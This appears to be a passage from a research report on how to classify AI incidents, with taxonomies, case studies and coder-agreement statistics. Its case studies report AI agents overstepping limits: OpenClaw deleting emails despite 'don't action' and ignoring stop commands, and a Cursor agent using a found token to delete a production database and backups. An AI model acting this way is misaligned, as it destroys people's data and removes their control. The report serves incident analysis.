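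Wang and colleagues go further and argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether it produces one", because all 12 modes appear at both levels. But a mode can appear at both levels and still be far rarer at one. Failure rates can't be calculated from incident reports, which don't count the tasks that went well. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their categories from a collection made up mostly of low-autonomy incidents.

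The study cannot show what share of all AI incidents are interaction failures either. The authors kept only cases they judged to arise in an interaction, so all 695 qualify. Dividing 695 by the original 3,754 records would not give the share, because those records came from a search only for agents.

### A person is always nearby

Every harmful AI incident involves people who use the system, supervise it or are harmed by it, so a coder who wanted to could classify any incident as an interaction failure. A developer might welcome that label because it spreads the responsibility.

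The term "interaction failure" is easily applied too broadly. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) lists 22 "human-AI interaction failures" from more than 660 hours of one user's work with Claude. They include arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would catch, which are system failures however closely the user is watching. The broad definition that Wang and colleagues use also includes such cases. They place ChatGPT's invention of Guardian articles under unclear provenance, but it is a system failure under the narrower definition used here.

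A label that fits every incident does not help anyone choose a repair. Safety research has had a similar problem with the term "high reliability". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, examine a definition that counts an organisation as "high reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They find it difficult to think of any operating organisation that this would exclude.

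The remedy is to base the label on things an investigator can observe. Settings, screenshots and logs contain evidence of what a person could know, see, stop and undo.

| Question about the person | Evidence of a breakdown | Evidence against one |
|---|---|---|
| Could they know what the system was able to do? | No screen displayed its permissions or current mode | The interface stated them clearly before the task began |
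| Could they see what it was doing? | It worked in the background or displayed only a final figure | It listed each action before carrying it out |
| Could they stop it? | The stop command had no effect, or the harm took seconds | A working control was within reach, with time to use it |
| Could they undo the result? | The action also destroyed the backups | Someone restored the earlier state |

An incident is an interaction failure only if the answer to at least one of these questions is "no", the missing ability made the harm more likely or worse, and neither a system fault nor a user's error is enough to explain the harm.

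Suppose a nurse enters a patient's weight as 85 instead of 58. The program displays the weight in large figures, prompts for confirmation and allows ten minutes to cancel the order. The nurse could know and see everything that mattered, and could stop or undo the order, so this is a use error even though it happened at a screen. Suppose instead that the program skips its conversion from pounds to kilograms. The nurse could not see this, but the overdose happened because the program departed from its specification, so it is a system failure, with the uninformative display as a contributing factor.

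Hindsight can still bias the coder, since anyone can imagine a better warning after an accident. The coder should therefore ask what a typical user could have done in the time available, with the system as it was configured that day. Coders may still disagree about whether a warning in small type was visible, but they can examine the warning itself.

### The OpenClaw agent that would not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well on a test inbox for weeks, but when Yue connected it to her larger, real inbox, it began deleting emails. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended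 the process there.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes this incident as a malfunction. That description is correct but incomplete, since the agent did break an explicit instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during "context compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the surrounding software condenses the earlier parts of a long session and can drop a rule in the process. The small test inbox may never have triggered compaction, which would explain why weeks of testing did not reveal the problem.

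Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Goldman (2026). Trusting the agent with her real inbox may have been overreliance, but she had tested it first and told it to wait. None of the accounts mentions a sign that the agent had lost her instruction. She could see the deletions but could not stop them from the device in her hand.

It is unclear whether Yue could undo the deletions. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. A coder should mark this question as undetermined until someone checks what Yue recovered.

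The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue tried to stop them. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an intervention or handoff failure because the deletions continued. Under the narrower definition, it is mainly a system failure, and the lack of a working remote stop is a contributing factor.

The classification also depends on why the stop commands failed. If OpenClaw's documentation promised a remote stop, the agent failed twice. If the commands were ordinary chat messages that could not interrupt a running task, Yue never had the control she thought she had. The repairs are different too. Developers could enforce the approval rule in software, where compaction cannot remove it, and add a stop button that works from a phone.

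### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Amazon blamed "user error" for the December 2025 outage in which its coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted an environment without the usual two-person approval. Kiro was using an engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected.

Wang and colleagues classify the Kiro incident as overextended authority. On their account, Kiro inherited both the engineer's permissions and the engineer's place in the approval process. One engineer, who was no longer making the decision, was enough to satisfy a control meant to bring in a second person.

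They describe the two-person rule as covering production changes generally, while Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, describes it as a rule for Kiro. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards, which suggests that some engineers could previously work without it. If so, the stricter rule for agents was not applied to Kiro because it was acting under the looser rule for people.

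Amazon denies that the agent's autonomy explains the outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, and called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Decoder reports that Amazon called it "a coincidence" that AI tools were involved and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

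The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. The agent's involvement would be a coincidence only if an engineer with the same role had been about as likely to delete the environment by hand. Amazon's public statement contains no figures to support this. Calling the incident "user error" also leaves unclear who erred, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who set up the role.

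Amazon's point about authorisation is more useful, because it identifies what a coder needs to find out:

- If Kiro displayed its plan to delete the environment and the engineer approved it, use error becomes more likely.
- If someone had switched off the authorisation requests, the engineer may have had no chance to see the plan.
- If Kiro should have asked and did not, the system failed.

The public evidence is already enough to answer some of the questions about what people could do. The engineer apparently did not know how much access Kiro would have, since the permissions were broader than expected. The second approver had no opportunity to stop the deletion. Restoring the service took about 13 hours, so nobody could undo the damage quickly. Amazon emphasises, however, that the outage affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

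Interaction failure is therefore the best provisional category, with the misconfigured role as a contributing factor. Kiro's activity log and its authorisation settings on that day could confirm or overturn this classification, and Amazon is most likely to have both.

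## Recording more than one cause

The deletion at PocketOS has a longer list of causes than the Kiro outage, and the companies involved emphasise different ones.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came across mismatched credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one for web domains in an unrelated file. Crane had not known that this token could also delete volumes.

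A single command then deleted the production database. Railway's API, which programs use to send the company instructions, did not require confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so PocketOS lost those too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The OECD monitor's entry, dated three days after the deletion, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. A coder should now record the outage and a temporary loss of data.

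Crane calls the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". That list omits PocketOS's own part in leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and keeping no recent backup outside Railway. Abdelwahab stresses that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that the token had the widest access available, but concedes that the API deleted volumes immediately, while customers who used Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse a deletion. In the trade press, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also divides the blame, naming the agent in its headline and the cloud provider in the line below.

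### One label, several labels or shares

With a single main label, each incident counts once, the totals add up to 100%, and a regulator can compare one year with the next. The coder also has to commit to an answer. But it is hard to decide what "main" means. At PocketOS, the earliest cause was the over-broad token, the last was an API that carried out the command at once, and the most surprising was the agent's decision to delete anything. Coders therefore need a rule, and they can get one from the order of the tests. If the system departed from its standard and this explains the harm, the main category is system failure, whatever else contributed.

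Giving an incident several labels helps the people who make repairs more than giving it one, since Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each find an entry to act on. But labels then outnumber incidents, so a cause that appears in 30% of incidents may make up only 20% of the labels, and readers easily confuse the two figures. Coders can also find more causes in a long investigation than in a three-paragraph news story, which makes well-covered incidents look more complicated than the rest.

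Percentages, such as 60% for the agent and 40% for the host, would suggest a measurement that nobody made, because a coder has no unit for weighing a model's bad decision against a missing confirmation prompt. They would, however, record several causes and still total 100%, and courts need shares like these to divide damages.

For most collections, the best compromise is to record one main category and list the contributing factors without percentages. Anyone who publishes totals can then report how often each cause was the main category and how often it appeared at all.

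### The MIT taxonomy and CSET's mechanisms

Peter Slattery and colleagues built the MIT causal taxonomy to organise the AI risks that other publications describe, and the AIID now applies it to incidents. A coder chooses one value for each of three variables, so labels within a variable cannot overlap:

- Entity is the main cause: AI, human or other.
- Intent is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal: intentional, unintentional or other.
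- Timing is when the risk arose: before deployment, after deployment or other.

The taxonomy's origin affects what its labels mean. The AI Incident Database defines the entity as the one that "is presented as the main cause of the risk". This definition suits a research paper, whose authors have a view on the cause. When it is applied to an incident, the label partly reflects how journalists reported the cause.

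Of 988 classified incidents, 699 (71%) have AI as the entity, 281 (28%) have a human and 8 have "other". The human incidents are not all use errors, because "human" covers a developer who chose poor training data as well as a user who used the system improperly. Nor are the AI incidents all malfunctions. The database lists 416 incidents as intentional, but only 289 have a human or "other" as the entity, so at least 127 of the AI incidents are intentional. This is possible because the definitions count an AI that someone programmed to deceive as intentional.

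An interaction failure belongs under "other", which includes ambiguous cases. That category has only 8 incidents, so most interaction failures were presumably classified as "AI" or "human". A separate MIT list of risk areas includes human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance and loss of human control. But it is not among the five largest areas, which account for 948 incidents and leave at most 40 for human-computer interaction and social and environmental harms combined.

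*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms from a close reading of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database (AIID), rather than from publications. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to match each route to harm with ways of preventing it.

| Mechanism | Intended harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Developers build an app that makes fake nude images of real people |
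| AI misuse | Yes | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to spread hateful messages |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Someone writes a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | No | An Arkansas program miscalculates care hours for over 19% of the people who depend on it |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Software flags 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declare more than half of those tests invalid |
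| Integration harm | No | Starbucks' scheduling software fits shifts to expected customers and leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

More than one of these labels may apply to an incident. Hoffmann checked them on a random sample of 200 incidents and found AI failure in 89, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, the public evidence did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Hoffmann reported those 48 separately instead of guessing, which is good practice whenever outsiders cannot tell two categories apart.

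Some interaction failures are classified as failures of human oversight, such as crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed back control less than a second before impact. Others are classified as integration harms, in which a system works as intended in an unsuitable setting. The dosing program that switches to children's doses could fit either category. Adding the two categories together would not give a count of interaction failures, because oversight failures also include cases in which supervisors had the information and time they needed but did not pay attention.

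### The study of 499 generative AI incidents

Hoffmann's sample suggests that malfunctioning AI is the most common problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reach a different result in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, using incidents drawn partly from the same database. To help policymakers and developers decide which risks to address first, they recorded what harm occurred, how it arose and who suffered it.

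The researchers combined the AIID and AIAAIC databases and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two affected groups and every failure mode that applied. When they could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

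| Group | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use 80, improper use 23, contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) 56, breach of contextual norms 36, weakness against hostile prompts 19, failed safeguards 13, failed common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection 86, poor training data 25, resource demands 3 |
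| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6, unclear capabilities or limits 3 |

The group totals exceed 499 because an incident can belong to more than one group. Use-related failures appear in 60% of incidents. Most incidents also harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked video.

Much of the use group's lead comes from how broadly it is defined. It covers "user error or user intention", so it includes both the clerk who steals opioids and the nurse who mistypes a weight. Without malicious use, between 103 and 110 incidents would remain, about as many as in design or in development. Improper use, the mode closest to use error, covers people who rely on AI for professional work without properly checking its output. It accounts for 23 incidents, less than 5%. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary users' mistakes cause most of the harm.

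Another boundary is between users and developers. If someone makes a fake nude image with an app built for that purpose, Li and colleagues can record malicious use, but they have no equivalent of Hoffmann's harm by design. They do recognise the developers' part, and criticise regulation that allows companies to build tools specifically for abuse. With a category for such tools, some of the responsibility now recorded under use would also appear under design. The coding instructions may also lead coders to record use, because they define a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally" contributed to the harm, and the last person to act before the harm is often a user.

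Deliberate harm is common in these two databases. Malicious use accounts for 198 incidents, more than twice as many as the next largest mode, problematic data collection, and it would still be the largest single mode however one grouped the others.

The finding about non-users partly follows from the same definitions. Li and colleagues define malicious use as helping to harm others, so the 198 malicious incidents would be expected to have victims besides the user. They also count communities and society as affected groups, so the 106 incidents of political or economic harm can also count as harming non-users. Slow damage to users rarely appears in a database of single events. Overreliance and addiction each appear once in the list of harms, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such effects could change the balance between harm to users and harm to non-users.

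Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found the opposite pattern. In their 639 incidents, which covered AI of all kinds, most of the harm was to the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. This is plausible because research on speech generators also found that most victims were not users. But Velázquez and colleagues classified their incidents with language models, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand under different categories. Someone would have to code the same incidents under both schemes to separate the effect of the technology from that of the method.

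An interaction failure has no obvious place in this scheme. The nearest modes are improper use and the two in the release group, which have nine incidents between them. A Canadian lawyer cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and explained that she had not known it could invent them. If nothing on the screen had warned her, a coder could reasonably record both unclear limits and her failure to check.

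For invented court citations, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use, and they consider both necessary for the harm. Such double entries are rare, though. The table contains 557 labels for 499 incidents, so if every incident has at least one label, at most 58 have more than one. Even when coders may record several causes, they evidently do not always find more than one in press reports.

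The wording of the main finding also changed. In a preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that most incidents "are caused by use-related issues". In the published version, they wrote that the incidents are "associated with use-related failures" and called their analysis "strictly correlative". The published wording is the one to quote.

### PocketOS under each scheme

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* contains a machine classification of the PocketOS deletion under the MIT taxonomy. The other rows of the table apply each scheme's definitions to the accounts by Crane and Abdelwahab.

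| Scheme | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | The token, the missing confirmation and the backups |
| CSET's mechanisms | AI failure, possibly with a failure of human oversight | The token and the backups |
| Li and colleagues' failure modes | Failed common sense or failed safeguards, both under development and evaluation | The token and the backups |
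| System failure, use error or interaction failure | System failure | The same conditions, unless the coder lists them as contributing factors |

"Failure of human oversight" is doubtful because nobody was supervising the command. Hoffmann's examples mostly involve people who had a chance to notice a problem and missed it, but Crane only learned of the deletion afterwards.

System failure is the best main category because the agent had a routine job in the test environment, nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a token that PocketOS had created for other work. The rule the agent quoted when Crane asked it to explain itself is weaker evidence. That rule prohibited destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the software that tracks changes in code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule may not have applied.

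All the schemes point to the AI, but this is weak confirmation because the three published ones mainly label what an AI system, its developer or its user did. None has a label for a hosting company that keeps backups beside the original data. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has the same gap, since it covers only technical causes. The OECD's reporting form at least lets a reporter call the AI a contributing factor. Wang and colleagues' 12 modes cover more of the PocketOS case, including the overextended authority and the lack of time to intervene.

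### Changing one thing at a time

Coders can use a counterfactual test to find causes that these labels miss. They imagine changing one condition while leaving everything else as it was, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. The PocketOS case illustrates the method, but the answers are reasoned guesses because nobody has rerun the incident with these changes.

| Change | The deletion | The long outage | What the answer assumes |
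|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the credential problem and waits | Prevented | Prevented | It would not have tried the same thing later in the job |
| The token permits only changes to domains | Prevented | Prevented | The agent would not have found another powerful token |
| Railway asks a person to confirm | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | The person reads the request, and the agent cannot confirm it itself |
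| Railway stores backups where the command cannot reach them | Not prevented | Shortened | PocketOS can restore a recent copy quickly |

The test requires the coder to be exact about each condition. "A narrower token", for example, is too vague an entry, because Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging or production. Crane complained that tokens did not limit what the holder could do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for the production environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live database. It is safer to assume that the token needed a limit on operations as well as on where it could be used.

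The coder also has to be exact about the harm. Separate backups would not have saved the database, but they would have given PocketOS a more recent copy to restore than the three-month-old one. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but does not say whether the recovery relied on them. If it did, a usable copy existed all along, and the length of the outage depended on how quickly Railway could find and restore it.

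Three of the four changes would each probably have prevented the deletion on its own, so the test cannot identify the main cause. Assigning percentages is also a problem, because the shares can depend on how many causes the coder lists. Suppose a coder gave the agent, the token and the missing confirmation a third of the responsibility each. Railway's actual repair was a different change, a 48-hour delay before the API permanently deletes anything. Adding the missing delay to the list would reduce each share to a quarter, although the incident was the same.

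Without limits, the list could go on indefinitely. The deletion would not have happened if PocketOS had never hired Railway, but knowing that doesn't help anyone prevent another deletion. The coder should include only changes that a particular party could reasonably have made beforehand, given what it knew or should have known. For example, Crane could have kept the token where the agent couldn't access it, though he would have needed to know what the token could do.

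The test can also miss real causes. Suppose a dosing program skips its conversion from pounds to kilograms, and the nurse also types too high a weight. If either mistake alone would have caused a dangerous overdose, correcting only one would not have prevented it, so neither would qualify as a cause under the test. When two faults could each have caused the same harm, the coder should also test whether the harm would still have occurred with both absent.

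A condition that passes the test belongs on the list of contributing factors. The main category still depends on who or what departed from the relevant standard. In the PocketOS incident, that was the agent.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

A court that divides damages among several parties has to assign each a share of the responsibility as well as identify the causes. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

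In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Cases of Note (2025) puts the victims' total compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share of that is about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, or 74% of everything the jury awarded, although its share of the fault was 33%. Someone who wanted a single label could cite the verdict as proof of either driver error or a defective car.

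The jury's percentages also reflect a judgement about fault, which depends on what each party should have done, not a measurement of how much each party's conduct physically contributed to the crash. Florida's rules include something close to a counterfactual test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, explains that under one of the state's two tests for a defect, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving out that design made the product "not reasonably safe". The court judges the product by what was known when the company made it, and coders could borrow this safeguard against hindsight.

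The plaintiffs proposed three changes: blocking Autopilot on roads like that one, watching the driver with a camera, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that more automatic braking would have caused more false alarms.

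The point about the accelerator is a serious objection to the proposed braking system. It is a weaker objection to blocking Autopilot, because McGee might have kept his eyes on the road if he had known he was driving without Autopilot. He might have reached for the phone anyway. No log can show what he would have done, so the jury had to judge.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending after the brief of 9 July.

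On this evidence, a coder could record the crash as a use error, because McGee relied on Autopilot while he was not watching the road. The coder could list the lack of a driver camera and the lack of limits on where Autopilot worked as possible contributing factors. The 67% and 33% figures belong in a separate field for legal findings, along with the court, the date and the pending appeal.

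## Checking that coders agree

A count of incidents is of little use if another coder, given the same reports and definitions, would have reached a very different count. Most coders would probably call the PocketOS deletion a system failure, but they could easily disagree about the Kiro outage. Comparing two coders' independent labels for a sample of incidents shows how much the labels depend on the coder.

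### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents to which both coders gave the same label, but it includes agreement by chance, which is highest when one label is very common. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, for example, 71% of the AIID's classified incidents have AI as the main cause and 28% have a human. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 58% of the incidents.

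In *Dog agility tunnel risks for incidents*, for example, coders watched videos of dogs running through tunnels in competitions and recorded what went wrong. Pairs of coders agreed on 94.6% of their decisions, but chance alone would have produced 87.7% agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement that chance left open the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

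A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. In the dog study, the coders gained 6.9 percentage points out of a possible 12.3, so kappa was only 0.56. (With more than two coders, the researchers used a variant called Fleiss' kappa.)

Suppose two coders classify the same 100 AI incidents. Each row of the table contains the incidents that coder A gave a particular label, split by coder B's label.

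| | B: system | B: use | B: interaction | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: system | 40 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| A: use | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| A: interaction | 7 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| B's total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

1. Add the diagonal, where the labels match: 40 + 12 + 15 = 67. Observed agreement is 0.67.
2. For each class, multiply the two coders' shares, then add the results: 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.39. This is the expected agreement.
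3. Apply the formula: (0.67 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) = 0.28 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.46.

On the Landis and Koch scale, which MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels are only conventions, and *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of errors behind surgical deaths, describes a kappa of 0.79 as moderate. It is better to publish the kappa value with its margin of error. For 100 incidents and a kappa of 0.46, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.61.

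When a class is very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even though the coders agree on nearly every incident. Some researchers therefore report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common each class is. Publishing the full table lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### What the person revising the codebook learns

An overall kappa of 0.46 indicates that the codebook, the written definitions and rules that coders follow, needs work, but it doesn't show where. To find out, the reviser can check agreement on one class at a time, merging the other two. For system failure, both coders put 40 incidents in the class and both leave 35 out, so they agree on 75.

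| Class against the rest | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use error | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Interaction failure | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Use error looks like the most reliable class by raw agreement, with system failure and interaction failure equal to each other. But use error and system failure have the same kappa, and interaction failure has a lower one. With 100 incidents, the gap between 0.50 and 0.38 could be due to chance, so the reviser should treat it as a reason to look at the disagreements.

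Of the 33 disagreements, 17 are between system failure and interaction failure. Coder A chose system failure and coder B interaction failure 10 times, and the reverse happened 7 times. The cause is more likely an unclear boundary in the codebook than one coder's preference for a label, which would have made the split more lopsided.

The reviser should read those 17 reports first. Perhaps one coder counts any unwelcome behaviour as a system failure, while the other looks for a written standard. Requiring both coders to name the standard the system departed from might resolve many of these disagreements. If it resolved all 17, kappa would rise to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on which label the coders agreed on. Resolving all eight disagreements between system failure and use error would raise kappa only to about 0.6.

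The table contains another trap. Both coders found 20 use errors, so their published totals would match exactly, yet they agreed on only 12 of the incidents. Something similar happened in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), in which one of the authors checked language models' labels for 100 incidents. The reported results give the models and the author 37 cases of overreliance each, but only 26 in common. Raw agreement was 78% and kappa 0.53. (The figure of 37 is hard to square with the description of the sample, half of which the models had supposedly labelled as overreliance.)

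After changing a definition, the coders should test it on new incidents, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones. They should also recheck every class. When the surgical researchers revised their tool, agreement improved on five of six measures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on "situational awareness". Their overall kappa was 0.69, lower than the kappa for any single category, because reviewers who usually agree on each of four questions will agree on all four less often.

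### How well trained coders agree

Wang and colleagues reported much higher agreement than in the example. Two of them independently screened 50 candidate incidents and reached a kappa of 0.85 on which to include. On 139 incidents, they reached 0.95 for the agent's autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 failure modes. Among the failure modes, agreement was highest on whether people knew they were dealing with an AI and lowest on whether an agent's behaviour had drifted over time.

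These figures came after more than sixteen rounds of revision. The researchers split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions. They also required evidence in the source reports and did not let coders infer anyone's intentions.

The same two people helped to write the definitions, so the figures do not measure how well a newcomer would do with only the codebook. They measure agreement on whether each mode was present in incidents already selected as interaction failures, not agreement on whether an incident was an interaction failure or a system failure. Some modes are also rare. If drift was as common in the 139 incidents as in the whole collection, its kappa of 0.74 depends on about 11 cases.

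The cause of an incident seems harder to code than the harm. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the failure mode. Press reports normally describe the harm, but coders often have to work out the cause themselves.

Better evidence probably helps coders agree. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* used completed healthcare investigations instead of news stories. Two researchers who classified 40 of them reached a kappa of 0.95 on the main type of incident. Agreement was still lower, at 0.82, on the more detailed question of what went wrong.

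Aviation researchers have tested coder agreement for longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, from the unsafe act to the influence of the organisation. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable reliability, which was higher when coders had more training and when researchers kept close to the original scheme. Critics objected that the review relied too heavily on overall figures for three of the papers. This is a serious objection because an overall figure can hide a category on which coders barely agree.

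Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, ran a larger test in which 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, classified 95 real causal factors, five for each category. They concluded that HFACS was reliable, both between coders and when the same coder repeated the task. But their participants received causes that someone had already identified. A coder with a news story about an AI agent has to find the causes before classifying them, and two coders can differ at either step.

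In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, three trained analysts applied HFACS to observations from heart operations and reached kappas of about 0.64 in both parts of the study. That is respectable agreement, but far too low to treat the coders as interchangeable. Wiegmann and Shappell, who devised HFACS, co-wrote all three of these papers, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

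A more detailed scheme can make raw agreement almost meaningless. The US Department of Defense's version of HFACS adds 147 fine-grained codes. If two coders each tick ten of them and have none in common, they still agree on 127 of the 147, or 86%, because both left those codes blank.

The aviation results suggest that a new AI scheme should have few classes, properly trained coders and no local changes once coding has begun. A project that changes a definition halfway through should recode the earlier incidents.

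### Classification by language models

Few projects can pay two people to read thousands of reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original version, which processed each AIID incident in two steps:

1. The model reads all the reports on the incident, summarises it, lists the harms and assigns the labels, including those of the MIT causal taxonomy.
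2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each type of harm. It receives only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings.

The tool records a short justification for every label and a confidence rating for each incident's analysis. A person who doubts a label can read its justification, though a plausible justification does not make the label right. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. He promised a further study and advised readers to treat trends as illustrative until then.

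MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page now reports that the tracker's tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The page cites an article that was still listed as forthcoming in November 2026.

In a pilot published in June 2026, MIT had two reviewers classify 10 incidents independently and then settle their differences to produce consensus labels. MIT compared eight models' labels with this consensus. On three of the five classifications, including the causal taxonomy, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. The models did worst on the risk levels of the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT rewrote the instructions for that part, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

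This supports the makers' claim only weakly. The human level was not high, with the two reviewers reaching a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk levels. Weighted kappa penalises a large gap between ratings more than a small one, so it suits a severity scale but not the three classes of incident failure, which have no natural order. For several classifications, changing a single incident moved the score by 10 percentage points. MIT also tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to improve them. A consensus removes some individual mistakes, so a model may match it more easily than one reviewer matches another.

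The causal result is the most relevant one for classifying failures, and every model clearly beat the reviewers on it. But it pools the labels for entity, intent and timing. Most reports make the timing obvious, so a model could do well overall by getting the timing right while still confusing AI and human causes. The larger study that MIT plans should report each label separately and use incidents that were not used to write the instructions.

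Other projects have found similar levels of agreement on related tasks. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators and a model labelled how organisations had responded to incidents in 300 records, and the model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model's kappa against two researchers' consensus was 0.76 on which work tasks an incident involved. This was below the reference level the researchers had set, so they tightened the instructions. Setting a target beforehand is good practice, because researchers can make almost any kappa sound adequate afterwards.

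Running the same model again does not replace a second coder, because the model can repeat its mistakes. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 repeated its labels 94% of the time over three runs, but that figure measures consistency and doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

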